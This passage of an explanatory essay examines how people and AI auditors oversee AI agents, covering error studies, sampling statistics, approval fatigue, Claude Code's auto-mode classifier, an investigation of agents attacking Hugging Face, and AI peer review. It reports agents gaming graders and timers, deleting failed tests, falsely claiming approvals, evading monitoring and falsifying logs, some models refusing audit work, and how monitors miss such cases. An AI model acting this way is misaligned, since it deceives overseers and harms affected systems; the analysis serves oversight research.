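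In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. Agents did not use this evidence in 60 of those runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

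For each error, Wang and colleagues then listed every control that would have reached it and picked the most direct one. A run can count towards several rows in the middle column.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model reads the evidence the worker did not use | 74% | 11 |
| A written definition of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
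| Checking beliefs against the real files, pages or accounts before acting | 43% | 17 |
| A rule for when to stop or give up | 40% | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

A control "reached" an error if it would have had the relevant evidence and could have acted in time. The separate model ranks first on this measure and tests rank last, but a model can have the evidence and still pass the error, as the agents in these runs repeatedly did. The ranking therefore doesn't show that a model would catch more errors than external checks would. Tests also suit programming much better than web research. Requiring a source for every stored fact was most often the most direct control, and a program can enforce much of this by refusing any entry without a source. The program can't tell whether the source supports the fact, so the separate model would still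 have to check that.

A fixed task definition ranks high, which fits the experience in mathematics, where people settled the statements before 1,000 agents began to prove them. In some of the failed runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task. A good solution to the wrong problem would have passed a check against that version. Wang and colleagues found faulty verification in 44 runs. Depending on the run, the verifier would have needed to check the source of a claim, the state of a file, or the user's original request.

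These percentages are rough. Claude annotated all the runs, nobody has yet checked its labels systematically against human ones, and a language model may overestimate what another language model would catch. In the runs where a human had already labelled the step where the error began, Claude's label was within one step of the human's 59% of the time. The researchers also did not rerun any task with a control added. Despite the study's title, many of the runs were short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger group and 33 in the smaller. The finding that agents ignored evidence they already had is the most solid, because each case is tied to a particular line in the record.

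### Work that has no external check

Some work has no right answer that anyone can write down beforehand. The bus company can reconcile its electricity costs, but no calculation can settle how much quieter streets are worth compared with a lower fare. A manager who asks for a persuasive letter or a well-designed screen can test the length of the letter and the size of the buttons, but little else that matters.

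Lean accepted both Fermat proofs, though the second was one-seventh the length of the first. Its acceptance shows that both are correct, but not which is easier to understand or whether either contains a worthwhile idea. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard takes the view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalisation can now do.

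Programs can check only part of open-ended research. A program can confirm that each paper cited in a literature review exists and contains the quoted words, but it has no list of the papers the review should have cited. It also cannot establish that a research question was worth asking. A forecast can be checked against the outcome, but only once the event occurs, which may be long after the company has acted.

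Most real tasks combine work that a program can check with work that needs judgement, so a team can check the figures mechanically and save its reviewers for the rest. But if a report's totals reconcile and all its links open, readers may also trust its recommendation, which no program has checked.

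## Which cases reach a person, and how well people check them

People do not have time to read everything agents produce, so most pipelines need an escalation rule for which cases go to a person. The rule helps only if it selects cases that contain errors and the person then finds those errors.

### Four ways to choose the cases

A pipeline can send a person the cases where its agents disagree, where a model's reported confidence is low, or where a mistake would have serious consequences. It can also send a random sample.

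Rules that send a case to a person when agents disagree or report low confidence would have missed the error in the bus example. The checker agreed with the draft, and neither agent had a reason to be unsure, because the notes and the draft both gave 1.4 kWh per mile. Under these rules, a false claim that every checker confidently accepts never reaches the human reviewer, so the reviewer's skill makes no difference.

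If the earlier worker is wrong on 100 of 1,000 outputs and the checker would be wrong on 50, with an error correlation of 0.3, they disagree on about 100 outputs. The worker is wrong on about 75 of those, so reading them is a very good use of a person's time. But even a perfect reviewer of disagreements would miss the 25 errors that both agents make, which are among the 900 outputs on which they agree. If the reviewer also read 100 of the 900 at random, they would find about three of the shared errors on average, with a 95% chance of finding at least one. Most of the shared errors would still get through, but the team would know that they exist and roughly how common they are.

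A rule based on stakes doesn't depend on the checkers' opinions either, so it can also bring an error they share to a person's attention. A writer in Internal Auditor, a magazine for the profession, checks low-stakes internal work quickly but always reviews by hand anything that goes to a stakeholder or into a final audit report. A similar rule would have sent the $420,000 electricity bill to a person, but it would miss shared errors in work that the team considers minor.

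### What a random sample can establish

If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 outputs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A team that reads 300 random outputs and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives approximately this upper limit. The same rule gives the limits quoted earlier for the Utah prescriptions.

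The 300 outputs are almost as informative when drawn from a million as when drawn from 10,000, so the share the team has to read shrinks as volume grows. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 cases without an error. At half an hour each, that is 1,500 hours of reading instead of 150. If the team finds three errors in 300, its best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

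A sample is also likely to miss rare but serious errors. If one output in 10,000 would do serious damage, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. Teams that face this risk also need a rule that sends high-stakes outputs to a person.

Auditing a sample of cases may discourage misconduct by agents that respond to incentives. In theory, even rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents cannot learn in advance which cases will be audited (Gans and Holden, 2026, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*). An agent that can rewrite its own logs breaks the first condition.

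### AI auditors that read transcripts

Teams also use models to read transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did, and flag those a person should see. To measure how well this works, researchers need transcripts that people have already labelled, which METR's *MALT* (2025) provides. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them.

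The collection covers two main kinds of misconduct: reward hacking (cheating on the test) and sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than the agent could). METR found 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. It found no severe cases of sandbagging in ordinary runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways, then had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the agent's written reasoning.

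Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave these transcripts to five AI auditors, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. When each auditor's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98%. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would have got them to do it, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

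Every auditor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems. o3 found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the grading function so that every answer would pass.

METR's own test a year earlier had found lower detection rates, 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging, at the same rate of false alarms. GPT-5 was METR's best auditor, so newer models can't fully explain the improvement. The exact detection rate for reward hacking is uncertain because there were only about a hundred cases.

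The auditors in Hall and Thompson's study still missed some of the trickier cases, and METR's auditors had also missed some obvious ones. In one of METR's transcripts, an agent had to make a program run faster. It replaced the computer's clock function so that the scorer would measure a running time a thousand times shorter. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, with the explanation that the agent had improved the program by legitimate means without interfering with any timers. METR found such cases by other methods, such as looking for suspiciously good scores.

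That case also shows why a model's confidence is a weak basis for escalation. METR's auditors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10, so a rule that sent transcripts with mid-range scores to a person would have selected few of them, and would have missed the one with the altered clock.

Sandbagging is harder to detect than cheating, which usually shows in the code, because a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest failure. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, its auditors got worse at detecting sandbagging, but their detection of reward hacking hardly changed. The 80% in Hall and Thompson's study is probably too optimistic for real use. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, and that an agent could sandbag simply by imitating a weaker model.

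### Why most flags can be false

Harmless transcripts usually far outnumber bad ones, so even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 1% of 100,000 transcripts are bad and an auditor catches 98% of them. It flags 980 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, but also 5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 4,950. Only about one flag in six is correct, and that proportion depends heavily on how common misconduct is.

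| Share of transcripts that are bad | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

The 2% row is close to one estimate from real work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Others falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work, so a team relying on the worker's account would have believed that a review took place when it had not.

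At ten minutes each, the 5,930 flags in the 1% example would take almost 1,000 hours to read. That is far less than the 16,700 hours needed to read all the transcripts, but still about half a year's work for one person. A reviewer who finds that five out of six flags are false may also start to dismiss flags without reading them.

Hall and Thompson conclude that today's auditors are better suited to estimating how common misconduct is than to catching every case. A team that knows an auditor's detection and false-alarm rates can estimate the share of bad transcripts from the share the auditor flags. In the example, this gives (5.93% − 5%) / (98% − 5%), or 1%. The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the team thought that rate was 4%, it would estimate that 2% of the transcripts were bad, and if it thought the rate was 6%, it would conclude that none were.

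Having people read a random sample of the flags is safer. In a sample of 300, about 50 flags would be right, which suggests that between roughly 730 and 1,230 of all the flagged transcripts are bad. Misses are much harder to measure. If people read a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts and found no bad ones, they could conclude only that the auditor had probably missed fewer than about 940, while the true number in this example is 20.

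### What people overlook in an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, reports three studies of how well people find an agent's errors. Each study had 12 participants who worked at a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code while displaying a trace of its plan, actions and screenshots.

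In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

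The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants' judgments of it were acceptable 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because the three designs were used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, as the bus pipeline's process would have.

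In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
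| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display raised accuracy from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37, a gain the researchers do not consider meaningful. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. People found errors faster with the new display but did not find more of them, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

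The check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The study had 12 participants, too few to detect a modest improvement. Participants could also use a browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

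Longer traces are impractical to review carefully. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

Checking only the final answer saves time but can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The same shortcut could have given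 a badly wrong answer on another batch of flies.

The same researcher had a quicker test for a different task, in which an agent classified leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two opposite waves. If it doesn't, the researcher can tell that something is wrong with the data without reading the log. However, the plot would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

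### Approval by habit

Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command that could do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. This could be sensible, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users are more critical of the plans the agent presents for approval, rejecting 39% of them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because plans give people more to disagree with, such as matters of taste.

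Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop, but testers who clicked through requests without reading may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

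Auto mode replaces many of these requests with a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. The model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands the model missed (about 5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so some commands were apparently hard for both to catch. Requiring both approvals would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

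This is strong evidence against routine permission requests, but weaker evidence about careful review. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own company's database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since its product is more useful when it interrupts people less.

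It also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Another model made these judgements. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading a file or editing one inside the project needs no approval. For riskier actions, the model first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, then reconsiders whatever the filter flags in a slower step with written reasoning. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the model did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results.

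Across 10,000 real actions, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two steps together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the slower step also let more harmful actions through. In a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. If 1% of 100,000 actions were harmful, the filter would produce 934 correct flags and 8,415 false ones, while the full system would produce 830 correct flags and 396 false ones. A reviewer would have far fewer flags to read, but about 100 more harmful actions would be missed. The miss rates are uncertain because the set of 52 actions is small, and the full system's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

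When the model blocks an action, the agent usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the matter goes to a person. Only blocks count towards these limits, so an action the model wrongly approves never reaches anyone. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not give an agent permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions on high-stakes infrastructure themselves.

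Inattentive reviewers also make random sampling less informative, because the usual calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. Under that assumption, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the true error rate below about 1%. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of errors, the same result puts it below only about 7%. A team therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewers notice before it can interpret a sample in which they found none.

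### Do agents push people out of the loop?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Agents also produce long records and frequent requests for approval, which encourage people to judge by quick signs, such as whether an explanation reads well.

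The problem could then reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever looks smooth, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage questions, even if no developer intends this.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that people must authorise while it works. They also doubt that better displays will solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust. The Microsoft studies support this point about explanations. The broader claim about lost skills has less support, since the paper reviews earlier research without making new measurements and describes some of the evidence as early. The testers' poor results late in a session are consistent with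 fatigue, but they can't show whether people lose skill over months.

Passi, who co-wrote both works, and Singh describe a related "oversight fallacy", the belief that adding a person to a process is enough to make it safe. They argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they understand what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. For example, a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Without these conditions, the person mainly takes the blame for failures that others caused. The planner in the bus example was in this position.

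Defenders of selective review can accept much of this criticism and still argue that the fair comparison is with what people did before, since human review was never complete. Reviewers at Anthropic skimmed many changes before the company added reviewing agents. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used AI reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluations because people could not feasibly read every transcript.

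Experienced users seem to have moved towards selective review on their own. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Anthropic, as quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, says people don't need to approve every action if they can step in when it matters. The figures are consistent with that view, but they don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Interruptions may also have risen partly because an agent that runs longer between approvals gives its user more to interrupt.

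In a simple calculation, selective review finds more errors than checking everything. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 outputs a week, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer has ten hours. Checking everything leaves 36 seconds per output. At a catch rate of 14%, similar to that of Anthropic's testers, the reviewer would find one or two errors. An auditor with the earlier error rates would flag about 59 outputs, leaving ten minutes for each. If the reviewer recognised 60% of the flagged errors in that time (an invented figure), they would find about six. Selective review would still find more errors as long as the auditor caught at least about a quarter of them.

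The calculation leaves out two of the critics' concerns. First, no person sees an error that the auditor accepts, which is a good reason to reserve an hour or two for random cases. Second, the 60% may fall each year, because a reviewer who sees only flagged cases and no longer does the underlying work might get worse at recognising errors.

Mitchell and colleagues do not oppose selective review in itself. They treat expert attention as scarce and recommend limits on what agents may do without approval, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's output, take breaks, change tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether companies will pay for these measures, and whether reviewers' skills will decline without them.

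### The evidence that would settle it

A field experiment could test much of this. A company would randomly assign teams either to approve each action or to use selective review with a random sample, and give both groups the same number of human hours. The experimenters would plant realistic errors and intercept any that got through before they did damage. They would count each group's missed errors and false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues already recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, to detect failing attention. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees.

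The planted errors would have to include some that the AI auditor accepts with confidence, because using only errors it flags would make selective review look better than it is. Each group would also need nearly 400 planted errors to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 50%.

A trial comparing selective review with approval of each action should run for at least several months, and the reviewers should take the same kind of test without AI at the beginning and the end. If selective review let fewer serious errors through and its reviewers kept their skills, the case for approving each action would be very weak. If its reviewers caught a steadily smaller share of errors, Mitchell and colleagues would be right that supervision wears people down, and any early advantage of selective review might disappear. Anthropic's experiment measured single sessions and the Microsoft studies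 lasted an hour per person, so neither can show which would happen.

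## Two cases: an incident investigation and scientific peer review

Two cases from 2026, though not trials of this kind, show in some detail what happens when people hand most of a large checking job to AI. In one, three investigators used agents to read records they had no time to read themselves. In the other, research teams had models review scientific papers, then compared the results with human reviews or with errors they had planted.

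### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outsiders access to the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they are unusually open about how they reached their findings and where they had to rely on AI.

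They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents shared. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a transcript of two million tokens takes 100 hours to read, so three people reading for twelve hours a day would have finished two in the six days.

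The investigators therefore gave nearly all the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A typical search looked for one kind of behaviour, such as an agent trying to warn a human. The model went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up passages in the transcripts, and sometimes sent another agent to read more. It wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy examples. The investigators ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts.

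The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final output.

Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could, but a single message or line of reasoning was hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding text. The agents' write-ups were also hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The researchers had to defer substantially to the agents. Unlike the planner in the bus example, they could open the underlying evidence, but they had time for only a tiny part of it.

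### What the searches missed

Several errors went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A later search specifically for falsified entries found 96 such transcripts, about 7% of the total, but the investigators came across several cases it had missed. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests.

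A search for agents that had considered alerting a human also returned false alarms, since only three to six of its ten cases were real.

These examples do not establish an error rate. Unlike the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's test, those in the investigation had no labels, so the investigators would probably never have learned of an event that every search missed.

One check exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. On the second visit, the team had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team drew 100 random messages from the message board and had agents look for each author among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the agents found the author for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and found a quarter of the authors.

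OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which the team already had. The agents found a likely author for 99 of the 100 messages in a new sample. Agents did the tracing both times, but the sample came from outside the transcripts, and a person could usually confirm a match by finding the message in its author's transcript. This test of whether the evidence was complete took little effort and led to a substantial revision of the findings.

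### When the analyst takes the agent's side

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

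The investigators had another analysis agent review the behaviour. It concluded that the first analysis agent may have overstated the problem, because the agent being investigated had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board and, for all it knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. Many of those other agents were taking part in the attack, so their approval was worth nothing.

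Both analysts played the matter down, so a team that only counted opinions would have seen agreement. The investigators did not see either analyst plainly lie and had no specific evidence that either understated the deception on purpose. More likely, both read the same agent's reasoning and accepted it too readily.

Anthropic's auto mode avoids some of this by hiding the agent's explanations from the model that approves its actions. This was of little use to the investigators, who also wanted to study the explanations. They could have had one analyst judge the actions before seeing the reasoning, then compared its account with that of an analyst that saw both from the start.

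A sceptical second reading that softens the first can be correct. In another transcript, an agent looked for a "less suspicious" way to load some code, and an analysis agent objected that "suspicious" referred to an automatic filter, not a human observer. The objection may well be right, but someone would have to read the passage to check.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, was also one of the models under investigation. It ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query. The investigators noticed no case in which Sol lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

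This matters most for the finding that agents often reasoned about evading automatic checks but very rarely about deceiving people. An analyst that interpreted the agents' reasoning too charitably would tend to produce the same result. OpenAI's own monitoring had also found nothing notable by then, which gives the finding some support. An open-weight model from another developer could have read the same passages on OpenAI's computers. That would have removed the conflict of interest, though probably not every shared blind spot.

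The investigators believe the work would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. They also believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. Better prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators remain less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

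Both judgements seem right, and some findings deserve more trust than others. A program can count messages, and the investigators could check their estimated times for actions against 20 exact times from OpenAI. But their table of motives for joining the attack depends on how an analysis agent read the reasoning of 100 other agents, and they had no time to inspect its labels in detail.

### Eight AI reviewers and one conference

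Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers usually read it and list its weaknesses, a process called peer review. At large machine-learning conferences they also give it a score. The authors reply in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs the arguments and decides.

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI models go through all four stages for 1,404 submissions to six conferences from 2021 to 2025. They used up to eight reviewers from different model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and compared the results with the recorded human judgements.

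Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as human reviewers agreed with each other, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, which limits how much each extra model can add, much as it did in Kohli's panel, where nine judges were worth two votes.

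The panel also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, even when Wei and colleagues pooled all eight reviews. An editor who treated the pooled list as complete would overlook those weaknesses.

Later stages did not correct the shared errors. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and measures against conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

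Nine models acted as adjudicators for the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine read the AI reviews and chose to accept a paper that the conference had rejected, but a majority agreed with the conference when they read the human reviews instead.

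The real area chairs read those same human reviews before making their decisions, so adjudicators who read them too were more likely to reach the same result. This may explain part of the gap. A fairer test would use reviews from new human reviewers who had no influence on the original decisions. Until someone runs that test, the increase from 5.8% to 11.2% is weak evidence that AI reviews lead to worse decisions.

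### Agreement with people is not the same as truth

The conference's decision is itself an unreliable standard. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two separate committees review the same submissions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the first accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021.

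If each committee accepts a quarter of the submissions, and the other committee rejects half of those papers, the two disagree on about a quarter of all submissions. The 11.2% on which nine models' verdicts differed from the conference's decision could therefore be mostly papers that a second human committee would also have decided differently.

The figure for missed weaknesses has a similar problem. It counts a miss whenever a panel leaves out a human reviewer's objection, even if that objection is mistaken or trivial. The main measure also doesn't count real flaws that only the models noticed. Wei and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the models resemble each other, but weaker evidence that they judge papers worse than people do.

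Human reviewers also miss many weaknesses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a general medical journal read a manuscript with eight inserted weaknesses. The reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none.

### Reviewers against planted errors

In November 2026, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. Because they had planted the errors, they knew what was wrong without needing a committee's opinion. They made three altered copies of each paper, nearly all with one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one elsewhere in the text. A subtle error might change the second decimal of a result, and a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The reviewers also read a clean copy so that the team could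 count false alarms.

There were 357 errors and twelve reviewing systems in total. The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that some of these systems found. "Short" means a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and "long" means 978 lines of instructions for the single models and a comparable set for Claude Code.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All errors |
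|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, short | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, long | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
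| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The long instructions helped Claude and Gemini a lot but did almost nothing for GPT-5.5, so a team that tested its prompt on one model could draw the wrong conclusion about another.

Tools helped where they provided something the model lacked. Claude Code runs on the same model as the two entries above it in the table, but it can execute programs, and it found more of the errors in numbers and mathematics. Skepthical, which the researchers built, is a set of specialist agents that uses software to check calculations and must retrieve the cited papers before judging a citation. That requirement probably explains its large lead on citation errors in astrophysics.

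Skepthical lost its lead on the machine-learning papers, where it found 53% of the citation errors and three other systems found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suspect that the models already have better knowledge of that field's literature. If so, looking up a source would help most when the subject is obscure, as with the energy table in the bus example.

Two open-weight reviewer models found at most 2.8% of the errors in either field, although one of them was trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews. Training a model to write like a reviewer evidently does not make it good at finding errors, and an editor who saw only its fluent report might not notice that it had missed them.

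Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. But three AI models decided whether each review had found each error, and the team compared their verdicts with a person's on only one paper. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so its lead reflects both that mix and its tools. In Litvak's similar test on psychology papers, the commercial tool Refine.ink found the most errors missed by all the other systems, but it was expensive per error caught.

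Other results are much less favorable. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 published, peer-reviewed articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for every article. When Hamroun planted one flaw in the method or statistics of each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

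Published articles can still be unsound, so some of the harsh recommendations may have been justified. The range between models is more informative. A reviewer that asks for major changes to every article does not help an editor decide which ones need them.

### Are AI reviews better than human ones?

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest case for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. If that result holds up, review quality is no longer a good argument for keeping people in the process.

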